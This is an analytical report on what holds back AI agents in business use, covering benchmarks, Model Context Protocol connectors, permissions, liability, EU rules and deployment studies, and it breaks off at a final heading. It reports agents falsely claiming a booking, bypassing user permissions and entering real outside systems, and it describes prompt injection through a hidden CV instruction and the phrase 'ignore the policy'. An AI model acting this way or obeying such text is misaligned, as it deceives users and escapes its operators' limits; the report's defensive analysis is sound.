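Public benchmarks provide thousands of labelled cases, but those cases may have little to do with a firm's own work. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, points out that models can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering bar exam questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the term *ecological validity* for a test's relevance to real settings. It reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience samples, which consist of whatever cases were easy to get. The mix of easy and hard cases in such a sample may be nothing like the mix a firm receives.

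Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which grades code changes by running tests, can be too high or too low. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR notes that the agents, which date from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would.

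But the tests also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* audited problems that models often failed and found this flaw in at least 59.4% of them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write such tests to check one particular change, not every valid solution. A model that scores 80% could therefore have solved more than 80% of the problems, while a project could accept less than 80% of its code.

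Rankings can change between benchmarks too. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges at predicting experts' preferences, but second from last on questions with correct answers. Benchmarks are still useful for deciding which models to try first, and some of the teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed used them that way.

### Tasks that a machine can check

Some tasks are easier to test because ordinary code can check the result. A program can run tests on new code, verify a formal proof line by line or look in a database to see whether a booking exists. There may be many correct ways to write the code or make the booking, and a good check accepts all of them. Anthropic recommends checking the database because an agent can report that it has booked a flight when it hasn't.

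A check that takes little compute can also run on every live output, not only on a sample. If a program compares the amount in every email with the payment record and stops any email that doesn't match, the retailer doesn't need 1,530 cases to estimate how often its emails state the wrong amount.

These checks cover only what somebody thought to include. METR's maintainers, for example, found code that passed its tests but wasn't good enough to accept. Checks can also be too strict. In one airline-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a policy loophole that gave the customer a better result, but the test marked the solution as a failure.

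A team can often redesign a task so that code can check more of it. The retailer could use a fixed template for the amount and the payment date, and have the model write only the apology. People or model judges would then only need to check whether the apology was suitable.

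## What do old systems, permissions and liability hold up?

When the retailer tests its refund component, the right records are already in the prompt and a wrong answer costs no money. In live use, the component has to fetch those records from other systems and act with somebody's authority, and the retailer is responsible for the result.

### Records that disagree and rules nobody wrote down

Suppose a customer has sent back her cracked kettle and wants her $80 back. The order system lists the kettle as delivered, and the courier's system shows no return. An experienced clerk knows the courier takes two days to record returns, so he waits and checks again. Nobody put the delay in the refund policy, because every clerk already knew about it. A model that follows the written policy would refuse the refund.

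*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 tasks with complications like these. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an old reimbursement portal. It has to pick the right amount out of messy receipts, find employee details in an earlier report, react to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

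The agents lost track of constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks, but they rarely had trouble with clicking or coding. Those mistakes reflect weaknesses in the models themselves, so models released since June 2026 may well do better. But even a perfect model can't look up a rule that only a clerk knows, so somebody has to write it down or the model has to discover it.

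Agents can discover some rules. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) let agents keep notes as they worked through tasks on three business platforms. On ERPNext, which firms use for accounts and stock, the agents found a setting that appears to require a sales order before each invoice but removes that requirement. Keeping notes raised the success rate on ERPNext by 5.3 percentage points. On ServiceNow, which handles internal requests such as IT support, it cut the cost per task by 44%. The researchers ran each set of tasks only once, with one model, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

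Those agents learned by trial and error on test copies of the software, whereas the retailer's agent would experiment with customers' money. Better models should therefore reduce this obstacle, but the retailer's staff will still have to explain how they make decisions.

### How the Model Context Protocol connects a model to a tool

Many programs have an *application programming interface* (API), a set of commands that other programs can send them. Every API is different, so a firm that wants to connect five AI applications to eight systems may need 40 separate connections. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives applications and systems a common format, so the firm needs only one piece of connecting software for each, or 13 in all.

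With MCP, an agent still picks a tool and gets back the result, but the protocol standardises how the agent's program, called the *host*, finds and runs the tools. If the refund agent needs the courier's record, a *client* inside the host requests a list of tools from the MCP *server*, a small program that sits in front of the courier system. The server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs, and the host adds these to the prompt. When the model picks a tool, such as "find parcel", the client passes the request to the server, which translates it into the courier system's own commands and returns the result.

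MCP has spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the kits that developers use to build with it, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so downloads don't measure the number of users. Security guidance from the US National Security Agency, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls MCP the de facto standard. Software companies such as Salesforce and Atlassian have added MCP support to their products, as tomassetti.me notes, so their customers don't have to build those connections themselves.

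A firm with its own system still has to write and maintain a server for it. Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026) describes a revision that broke compatibility with earlier versions. Previously, a client had to open a session and keep returning to the same copy of a server. Now each request contains everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it. This makes large systems easier to run, but developers had to change existing servers. The maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature.

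MCP also doesn't solve the problem of the missing return. It can give the model the order record and the courier's record in a tidy format, but it can't determine which is up to date.

### What breaks in these connections

Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, studied faults that developers had reported and closed on GitHub. They started with 13,555 projects that contained an MCP server written in Python and kept 279 after removing unpopular and unsuitable ones. Those projects had 3,282 usable bug reports, of which 407 concerned MCP. The researchers sorted these 407 by hand and assigned 419 labels, since some reports described more than one fault.

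| Where the fault was | Example | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Between the server and its tools | A tool expects inputs in a different format from the one it advertises | 31.7% |
| Between the server and the host | The host looks for the server in the wrong folder | 28.6% |
| In the server's own setup | A library is missing or is the wrong version | 27.4% |
| In the documentation | The instructions contain a mistake | 6.9% |
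| In ordinary programming | A typing error in the code | 5.3% |

Only 17 labels, or 4%, concerned the language model, but the researchers set out to study faults in the servers, so this figure is not the share of failures that models cause. In their survey of 41 people who work with MCP, 53% had run into faults involving the model. Two thirds had encountered problems with the results that tools return, such as a reply too long for the model to read. The faults that took the most effort to repair involved *authentication*, or proving to another system who is asking. The researchers had collected more than 10,000 email addresses for the survey, so the 41 people who answered may not be typical.

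A better model inside the refund component can't install a missing library, but most of these faults are ordinary software problems that coding agents can help fix. Better models should therefore make connections cheaper to build and maintain, even where they do little for the component that uses those connections. Authentication may improve more slowly because fixing it often requires cooperation from whoever controls the other system.

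### Connectors, direct commands and the screen

An agent can also work without ready-made connectors, either by writing its own code to call an API or by operating a program through the screen as a person would. Bechard and colleagues compared all three methods on 729 tasks across ServiceNow, ERPNext and GitLab, a platform for software projects. Their screen-operating agents worked in a web browser and could read each page's structure as well as see the page. The table gives the success rate and the average cost of model calls per task for two of the four models.

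| How the agent worked | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made MCP connectors | 39.2%, $0.58 | 37.1%, $0.11 |
| Web browser | 79.9%, $3.97 | 68.9%, $0.69 |
| Its own code, using the API | 78.7%, $1.22 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

The connectors did badly because they lacked the right tools. In one task, an agent asked to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead. The ServiceNow connector had 83 narrow tools, and no model completed more than 19% of tasks with it. ERPNext's had seven general ones, and every model completed at least 55%. When the researchers gave agents a single tool that could send any API command, nearly all the gap disappeared. The fault therefore lay with these free, off-the-shelf connectors rather than with MCP, and a firm that builds its own could do much better.

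Some functions have no usable API. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, for example to see what that person can see. Agents that used the API called what looked like the right command and got a reply indicating success, but nothing changed. Switching users in the browser took two clicks. If an old program has no API at all, an agent may have to work through its screen.

Agents have become very good at short tasks on a screen. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports a 93.5% success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks that typically take a person about two minutes. People completed 72.4% of the tasks in the original version, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026).

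Results vary more across kinds of device. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks that took people an average of 3 minutes 21 seconds. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. The strongest models beat people on Linux, but the best model results were 26 percentage points below people's on macOS and 34 points below on iOS. On the long, repetitive tasks in *OS-Marathon* (2026), an older model, GPT-5.4, completed 11.5%, while people completed 82.6%.

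Whether an agent works through a screen or an API may soon matter less than how long the task is. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same model either a screen or an API, and its scores differed by at most four points on all four sets of tasks. Those tasks involved moving through 3D scenes and marking objects in images, so they are only indirect evidence about office software. But Aggarwal and Welleck also cite work in which the strongest agents do at least as well through the screen as through APIs.

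Better models could therefore largely overcome the lack of an API in old programs, at least for short tasks. But at Opus 4.6's average of $3.97 a task, handling the retailer's 100,000 requests through a browser would cost $397,000 a year, compared with $122,000 through an API. Cheaper models will reduce both figures, but reading a screen at every step will probably still cost more than sending a command.

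### Whose permissions should an agent have?

The single tool that could send any command worked almost as well as the agent's own code, but it is much harder to restrict than a connector with a narrow purpose. For example, a connector that can only look up parcels can't issue refunds, whatever command the model sends.

Most access controls assume that the user is either a person or a fixed program. The retailer's clerks can open any customer's record, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will need. The retailer relies on their training and their fear of losing their jobs to stop them from browsing. Its overnight billing program can also read every record, but it runs only the steps that programmers wrote and reviewed. An agent given the same access would choose its own steps, as a clerk does, and take them at the speed of a program. Nobody would have reviewed those steps in advance,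 and nothing like the fear of dismissal would restrain it.

The retailer could let the agent borrow the rights of whoever started the task. This works when a clerk asks the agent to find an order, since the agent can't see anything the clerk couldn't. But the agent can then also do everything else the clerk is allowed to do, including things unrelated to the task. In the refund system, a customer starts the task, and customers have no right to read the courier's records. The agent therefore needs its own account, with rights that depend on which customer it is serving.

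Until recently, the software for connecting agents made such rules difficult to apply. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), explains that a firm could not allow or refuse a single call by one agent for one user without first reconstructing what had already happened in the session. The July 2026 revision of MCP made this easier by putting the necessary details in each request. The MCP blog also describes an extension that lets a firm grant access centrally, through the system it already uses to manage staff accounts.

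These changes let a firm enforce a rule once it has chosen one, but choosing is harder when several organisations are involved. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a request may pass from a user through a host, a client and a server to systems that belong to other companies. The courier has to decide whether to trust the retailer's agent, and on whose behalf that agent is acting.

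TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* notes that the MCP specification leaves consent, privacy and tool safety to the developers who build with it. The NSA found that many of them had set up weak access controls and poor procedures for approving actions.

Better models would change little of this. A firm might reasonably give broader permissions to a model that made fewer mistakes, but the courier would still need to know who was making the request and what the retailer had authorised.

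### Why models can't reliably ignore instructions in data

A customer who writes "ignore the policy" in a refund request is attempting prompt injection, but an attacker doesn't have to use the system directly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, the model may do so.

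Databases had a similar problem. Attackers typed database commands into boxes on web pages, and poorly written programs ran them. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that models may never have an equally complete fix, because they have no separate channel for instructions. Developers can mark some text as data and train the model to give it less weight, but this only makes the attack less likely to succeed.

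Defenses against prompt injection can make a successful attack quite unlikely. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, its model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of those hidden in outside content. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, 24 attempts would give about an even chance that at least one worked. Real attempts differ in skill and aren't independent, so this only illustrates why a high score may not be enough. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a researcher at OWASP, a software security non-profit, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

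David C therefore recommends designing the system so that a successful attack does little harm. He favours one rule in particular, that a model should have no more rights than the person whose text it is reading. Under this rule, the retailer's agent could look at the customer's own order and request a refund, and ordinary code would decide whether the request was within the payment limits. A customer might still trick the agent into requesting a refund they weren't due, but couldn't use the agent to reach anybody else's account.

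Every such limit also makes the agent less useful. Suppose the agent can arrange refunds only up to $100, and 85% of requests are below that. A customer who tricks it gets at most $100 per order, but clerks have to handle the other 15% of requests, so the most the retailer can save falls from $600,000 a year to $510,000. If the agent can see only one customer's records, it can't leak anyone else's, but it also can't notice that five customers at the same address have all reported a cracked kettle.

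Limits on agents are useful even when nobody is attacking. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that, in 2026, agents they were testing entered real outside systems.

Better models should reduce the risk of prompt injection, and firms may then relax some of these limits. If David C is right, some risk will remain, and he advises against using a model at all where a firm can't tolerate it.

### Who pays when the component is wrong?

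Air Canada had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's wrong advice. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but a tribunal rejected this, according to tomassetti.me. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions don't bind courts elsewhere. The case also didn't settle whether a firm in Air Canada's position could recover the money from the chatbot's supplier, which would normally depend on their contract.

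The result is not very surprising, since firms already pay for many of their employees' mistakes. But a component can repeat a mistake more often than an employee can. A clerk who misunderstands a new returns policy gives wrong answers to her own customers until a colleague notices, while a component that misreads the same policy could give the wrong answer to about 270 customers a day. The earlier estimate of $200 per uncaught error treats errors as separate events, so it may understate the cost of many customers complaining or suing together.

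A better model makes fewer mistakes, and so reduces what a firm can expect to pay. It doesn't change who pays.

### Rules for high-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. Handling refunds for kettles would probably not be classed as high-risk. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

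The technical standards weren't ready, which was one reason for the delay. A firm that follows an official standard is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement. The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

Since August 2026, firms have had to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Banks now have more time to meet the rules on lending decisions, but a bank that starts building today can't be sure what it will have to demonstrate in December 2027, however capable its model is.

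### Keeping records that an auditor can use

Some industries already have record-keeping rules that apply to any software they use. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient records, and to give every user a unique identifier. If an agent worked under a nurse's account, the log wouldn't show which of them had looked at a record. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will similarly require firms that use these systems to keep their logs for at least six months. Limited logging is one of the weaknesses the NSA found in MCP systems.

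A bank can store the prompt, the reply and the model version fairly easily, but explaining a decision a year later is harder. The provider may have retired the model, so the bank can't run the case again, and the reason the model wrote at the time may not be what produced the answer. The bank can avoid part of this problem by having the model only extract facts from documents, such as an applicant's income, while ordinary code applies the lending rules. An auditor can then check each fact against its source and run the rules again. Better models would extract the facts more accurately, but the bank would still have to keep the records.

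## What do the systems that reached production look like?

An agent is *in production* when people rely on it for real work. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied how teams build such agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents.

The researchers began with large technology companies in their professional network, then looked for teams in other industries and at firms of other sizes. Fourteen of the 20 systems were in production and six were pilots with real users. The researchers also distributed a survey through conferences, an online course and social media. Of the 306 people who responded, 86 described an agent in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so most percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers.

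### A few steps, then a person

Sixty respondents said how many steps their agent ran before a person stepped in. For 68% of them it was at most ten, and for 47% fewer than five. The retailer's 20-step refund agent would be unusual in this group.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the main steps in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each step but can't change the plan.

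Fourteen teams used a provider's models without training them further. Further training takes a lot of work, and a team may have to repeat it when the model changes. Most teams chose the strongest models they could get, because the models cost very little compared with the pay of the doctors or senior engineers whose time the agent saved. The retailer can justify spending less on a model, since it is replacing only $6 of a clerk's time. Even with unmodified models, some teams had to keep an old one running because its replacement broke part of the agent.

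Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% had people check outputs, 52% had a language model judge them, and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no evaluation set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests.

People were the main users of 92.5% of the surveyed agents, and other software was the main user of the rest. This fits the claim that models have so far changed little inside existing systems. But the survey asked about agents, so it would miss a program that calls a model once to sort invoices.

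### How unreliable agents get into production

Of the 29 respondents who ranked their difficulties, 11 (38%) put technical performance first, more than chose any other category. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle, but the category also includes speed, scale and computing resources, and only 11 people chose it. The interviews are better evidence. Seven teams depended on expert review because their tests covered too few cases, and five found that errors increased as tasks became more complex.

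Pan and colleagues explain that the teams could put even unreliable agents into production by restricting what the agents could do, so that a mistake would do little harm.

| Restriction | Example from the interviews | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | An agent diagnoses a fault in a live system and files a report, and an engineer makes the repair | The engineer's time on every repair |
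| Sandbox (a copy separate from the live system) | An agent rewrites and tests code in the copy, and the code goes live only after automatic checks | Work that no automatic check covers |
| Wrapper (a limited set of commands in front of the real ones) | An agent can use only those commands and can't see how the system behind them works | Tasks that need other commands |
| The user's own permissions | An agent can open only what the employee it serves can open | Tasks that need wider access |
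| Internal users | Staff who can recognise a mistake use the agent before customers do | The benefit of serving customers directly |

Six teams limited security risks by giving agents read-only access, the most common method, and three used sandboxes. Read-only access makes an agent usable without making it more accurate. Suppose an agent misdiagnoses one fault in ten. If it can change the live system, a wrong diagnosis might lead it to take a website offline, but if it can only file reports, the mistake just wastes some of an engineer's time.

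Some restrictions are hard to enforce. The team that gave its agent each user's permissions found that the agent could bypass them when tools or documents had conflicting settings.

The study's main results cover only agents that reached production or a pilot, so they can't show that the restrictions helped those agents get that far. Teams that failed may have used the same restrictions. When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research projects to the sample, agents ran for more steps before a person stepped in. This may be because teams tighten the limits before release, or because less restricted agents never get released.

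### Experiments that stay experiments

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about which uses of AI in software development their companies had tried and which were in use. These companies mostly use models to write and check software, so the study offers little evidence about software that calls a model while it runs. But the companies face a similar problem, because they have to trust an agent's output before they can act on it.

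The researchers gave each company the highest level it had reached in everyday work.

| Level | How the company uses AI in software development | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff use tools that the company doesn't provide | 0 |
| 1 | The company provides assistants | 7 |
| 2 | Agents handle specific tasks, such as reviewing code | 4 |
| 3 | Agents delegate parts of a larger job, under human direction | 1 |
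| 4 | Agents build complete software from a general description | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rebuild software on their own | 0 |

All the Level 2 companies had people verify the agents' work, and no agent completed a whole stage of development alone. Four obstacles came up repeatedly:

- Companies had scattered the information an agent needed across code, documents and regulations, and there was often too much for it to use at once.
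- Models did poorly with companies' own programming languages, hardware tools and internal terms, which rarely appear in training data.
- Output varied from run to run, and tests couldn't establish that it did what the company intended.
- Confidentiality rules stopped some data from leaving the premises, so companies often had to run smaller, weaker models themselves.

Experiments at four of the 12 companies went beyond everyday use. One company, in a safety-regulated industry, built a group of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, assessed the severity of each and produced a table of requirements. A person only had to evaluate the result. But safety work required documented limits on the tool's behaviour, and the company couldn't provide them for a system whose output varied.

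Another company used agents to review code, including code in its own languages, and reported that this cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours. It had not put agents in charge of the wider process. The other two used only assistants in everyday work. One was trying agents that search for product information, and the other was evaluating agents that review code.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues give two reasons. Agents lack information that the company's developers have, and companies can't check output as fast as agents produce it. These reasons explain the four companies' experience fairly well. The other eight reported no experiments beyond their everyday use, so some of them may not have tried. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI, so companies in general are probably less advanced than these 12.

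### Has the pattern held?

Models have improved a lot since Pan and colleagues did their interviews. Half of the teams they interviewed said they used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, and the longest time horizons have grown more than tenfold since o3. Later field studies address different questions, but they describe similar restrictions.

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) examined 51 successful deployments at 41 organisations. In 46% of them, a person worked alongside the AI or approved each output. In 34%, the AI did over 80% of the work and people reviewed exceptions or final outputs. Only 20% used agents that completed multi-step tasks on their own.

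Firms that checked less of the output reported larger productivity gains. The median gain was 71% where people reviewed only exceptions or a small sample, and 30% where they approved every output. Pereira and colleagues caution that this difference partly reflects the choice of tasks, because firms keep full approval for regulated or high-stakes work. Their averages by type of work support this. Field service gained 80% even though people approved every output, while claims processing gained 50% with people reviewing only exceptions.

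Pereira and colleagues also conclude that the organisation, never the AI model, made the difference between good and bad results. A sample of successes can't establish this, because every firm in it had a model good enough for the job. They did ask about earlier failures, and 61% of the projects had followed at least one. Firms usually blamed these failures on poor processes or leadership, but they may also have had a better model when they succeeded. The playbook gives two conflicting interview periods, one ending in January 2025 and the other in February 2026, so it is unclear which generation of models it describes.

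Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of agents' actions rather than interviews. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Claude estimated from partial records that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent can usually undo a mistake.

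The same research suggests that people relax restrictions as they gain experience. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent act without approval for each step in about 20% of sessions. Users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, probably because many had switched from approving every action to stepping in when they saw a problem.

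Claude Code's longest runs nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady across model releases. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That is plausible, but Anthropic earns more when agents do more work.

In August 2026, the Chinese technology company Tencent still restricted the agents that maintain its recommendation systems. *RecSys Factory* (2026) reports that an agent can propose a change, but an operator decides whether to make it. Each new line of business takes about three to six person-months to set up, plus 40 to 80 hours of review a month, or up to about half of one person's working time.

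It is less clear whether reliability is still the main obstacle. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed over 1,300 professionals around the end of 2025, and 32% named quality as a top barrier. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* surveyed over 500 technical leaders at about the same time, and 46% named integration as a challenge, 42% data quality and 39% managing change. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, and both companies sell products for building agents.

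### Airbnb and Klarna

Airbnb has gradually expanded its AI assistant for customer service. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that the assistant had reduced the need for human help by 15%. After introducing it in English, French and Spanish across North America, Airbnb told shareholders that the assistant was resolving about a third of issues without a human agent. Airbnb (2026) reported that this share was over 40% in the first quarter of 2026, and Customer Experience Dive reported nearly 45% for the second.

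Fortune (2026) described the latest figure as 45% of user inquiries, but it covers only inquiries that start with the assistant. It probably also overstates the work saved for staff, because the assistant is likely to resolve the easier issues. If those issues would have taken a person five minutes each and the others take ten, the assistant removes 29% of the work. Airbnb also reported that its cost per booking fell by about 10% in a year, though other changes may have contributed.

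The Swedish payments company Klarna moved faster. According to *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Klarna's assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, early in 2024, or about two thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time staff.

Klarna laid off staff and paused hiring, but in May 2025 it began bringing back human agents, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees*. Its chief executive said customers should always be able to speak to a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions. Klarna had also laid off staff with valuable knowledge. The company reported no drop in customer satisfaction.

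Klarna scaled back its attempt to manage with so few people, but it kept its AI assistant. Late in 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) nevertheless includes Klarna among companies whose AI failed to deliver the expected results.

The other example in *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) is Ford, which put 350 experienced engineers back on quality checks in June 2026. Ford's experience is weak evidence about language models because its automated quality systems may not have used them.

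Airbnb's and Klarna's assistants did similar work, and both resolved many routine requests. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told analysts that an assistant has to pass customers to a person at the right time, according to Customer Experience Dive. Passing customers on works only if the firm has enough people who can deal with the harder requests, and Klarna had cut too many of them.

### Which tasks need less supervision?

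Pereira and colleagues found that their ten agent deployments had four features in common. The tasks came up often, success was easy to define, the firm could recover from errors, and the agent could reach the data it needed. A password reset usually has all four, but a disputed payment may depend on facts that aren't in any system, and the customer and the shop may disagree about the correct answer.

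One of the ten was at a regional supermarket chain with about two dozen stores. The chain's system decides what to buy, when and from which supplier, without a person approving each order. The project's leader reported that waste fell by 40% and empty shelves by 80%. The chain soon learns whether an item has sold, expired or run out, and one bad order of lettuce costs little. The system relies partly on demand forecasts, which may not come from a language model, so the case is better evidence of which tasks suit automation than of what language models can do.

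Booking a roof repair is much harder to automate. Marissa Mayer, a former head of Yahoo, runs Dazzle AI, a start-up that builds consumer agents on leading models. In November 2026 she said that these models were good at finding services but could make mistakes when booking the work. Dazzle therefore passes some tasks to human contractors. Agents built on models from companies such as Meta and OpenAI have particular trouble with tasks that require a phone call. A call also commits the customer to a date and a price, and the agent can't easily check that the roofer has understood.

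### What the restrictions cost

In most of these systems, a model gathers information and proposes an action, ordinary code limits what the model can access or change, and a person decides at least the difficult cases. This design lets firms use models that make mistakes, but it also limits how much the models can save.

Suppose the retailer's agent recommends a decision on every refund request and a clerk spends $2 of working time reviewing each one. Even a perfect model that cost nothing to run could then save at most $4 of the original $6 in staff time per request, or $400,000 a year. If clerks reviewed only a fifth of the requests, the limit would rise to $560,000.

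Firms may also underestimate how much human supervision AI needs. 凤凰网 cites a February 2026 survey by the career-transition company Careerminds of 600 human-resources staff who had taken part in layoffs. In 54.6% of cases, they said the layoffs hadn't been worth it because the AI needed more supervision than expected.

As long as the retailer keeps full approval, a better model can reduce the number of errors clerks miss, but it can't save the $2. If clerks record every decision they overrule, though, full approval can provide some of the evidence the retailer needs to end it.

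Pan and colleagues think human oversight may last as a deliberate design choice. That seems likely for clinical notes, which the law required doctors in Pereira and colleagues' study to approve. But keeping full human approval for kettle refunds after the agent no longer needed it would cost the retailer $200,000 a year.

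## How much does faster coding speed up a whole software organisation?

A better model can save a retailer only part of the work of handling refunds if a clerk still has to approve each one. Programming has a similar problem, and researchers have measured it more carefully there than in most other fields. Most of the software that programmers write with a model's help doesn't use a model itself, but their experience shows what happens when one task in a longer process becomes very fast.

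### One fast step in a longer process

Suppose the retailer wants a new refund form, which takes 20 working days from idea to release. Writing the code takes six of those days. The other 14 are spent deciding what the form should do, designing it, reviewing the code, testing it and waiting for a release date. If a coding agent writes the code ten times as fast, the six days shrink to 0.6 and the whole job takes 14.6 days, a speedup of 1.37 times. Even if the code appeared instantly, the job would take 14 days, a speedup of 1.43 times.

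This is an example of Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors, but it applies to any series of steps. If one step takes a share *f* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

times as fast. The result can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), however large *k* is. With *f* at 30%, going from a tenfold to a hundredfold gain in coding speed raises the overall gain only from 1.37 to 1.42.

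The law assumes that the other steps take as long as before. *Let's talk about LLMs*, an essay by a web programmer, quotes an example from the chief executive of Tailscale, a networking company. Claude writes some code in 3 minutes instead of 30, but a colleague still takes five hours to review it. The total time falls from 330 minutes to 303, so the whole process is only 1.09 times as fast.

Faster coding can even make the other steps slower. Suppose the retailer's programmers submit eight changes a day and its reviewers can handle ten. If coding agents double the submissions to 16, reviewers get through ten and the backlog grows by six a day. After 20 working days, 120 changes are waiting, and a new one waits 12 days for review. The team delivers 25% more changes, but each takes much longer to reach users.

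### Brooks's argument against a tenfold gain

Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in his 1986 paper *No Silver Bullet* that programming has two kinds of difficulty. *Accidental* difficulty comes from the tools. For example, some programming languages require programmers to manage memory by hand, while others do it automatically. *Essential* difficulty comes from the problem itself, such as working out what the program should do in every case and how its parts fit together.

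Brooks predicted that no single development would make programming ten times as productive within a decade. If accidental difficulty takes up a share *a* of all effort, removing all of it makes programmers 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times as productive. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least 9/10, and Brooks thought it was lower. *Let's talk about LLMs* expresses doubt that removing all the remaining accidental difficulty would even double productivity in many mature fields.

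Brooks also suggested, as a rule of thumb, giving a third of a project's time to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. With that split, making coding ten times as fast speeds up the whole project by 18%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the limit applies only to tools that don't help with the essential work, and models can now do some of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

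If models made coding ten times as fast and also halved the time spent on testing, a project that followed Brooks's rule would go 1.67 times as fast. If they halved planning time as well, it would go 2.3 times as fast. Making the whole project ten times as fast would still require eliminating nearly all of the time spent on planning and testing.

Faster coding could also make planning easier. Brooks argued that clients can't specify exactly what they need until they have tried some versions of the product. If the retailer can try three refund forms in a week, it may discover much sooner that customers want to ask for a replacement lid, though somebody still has to try the forms and choose one.

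### What METR's trials found

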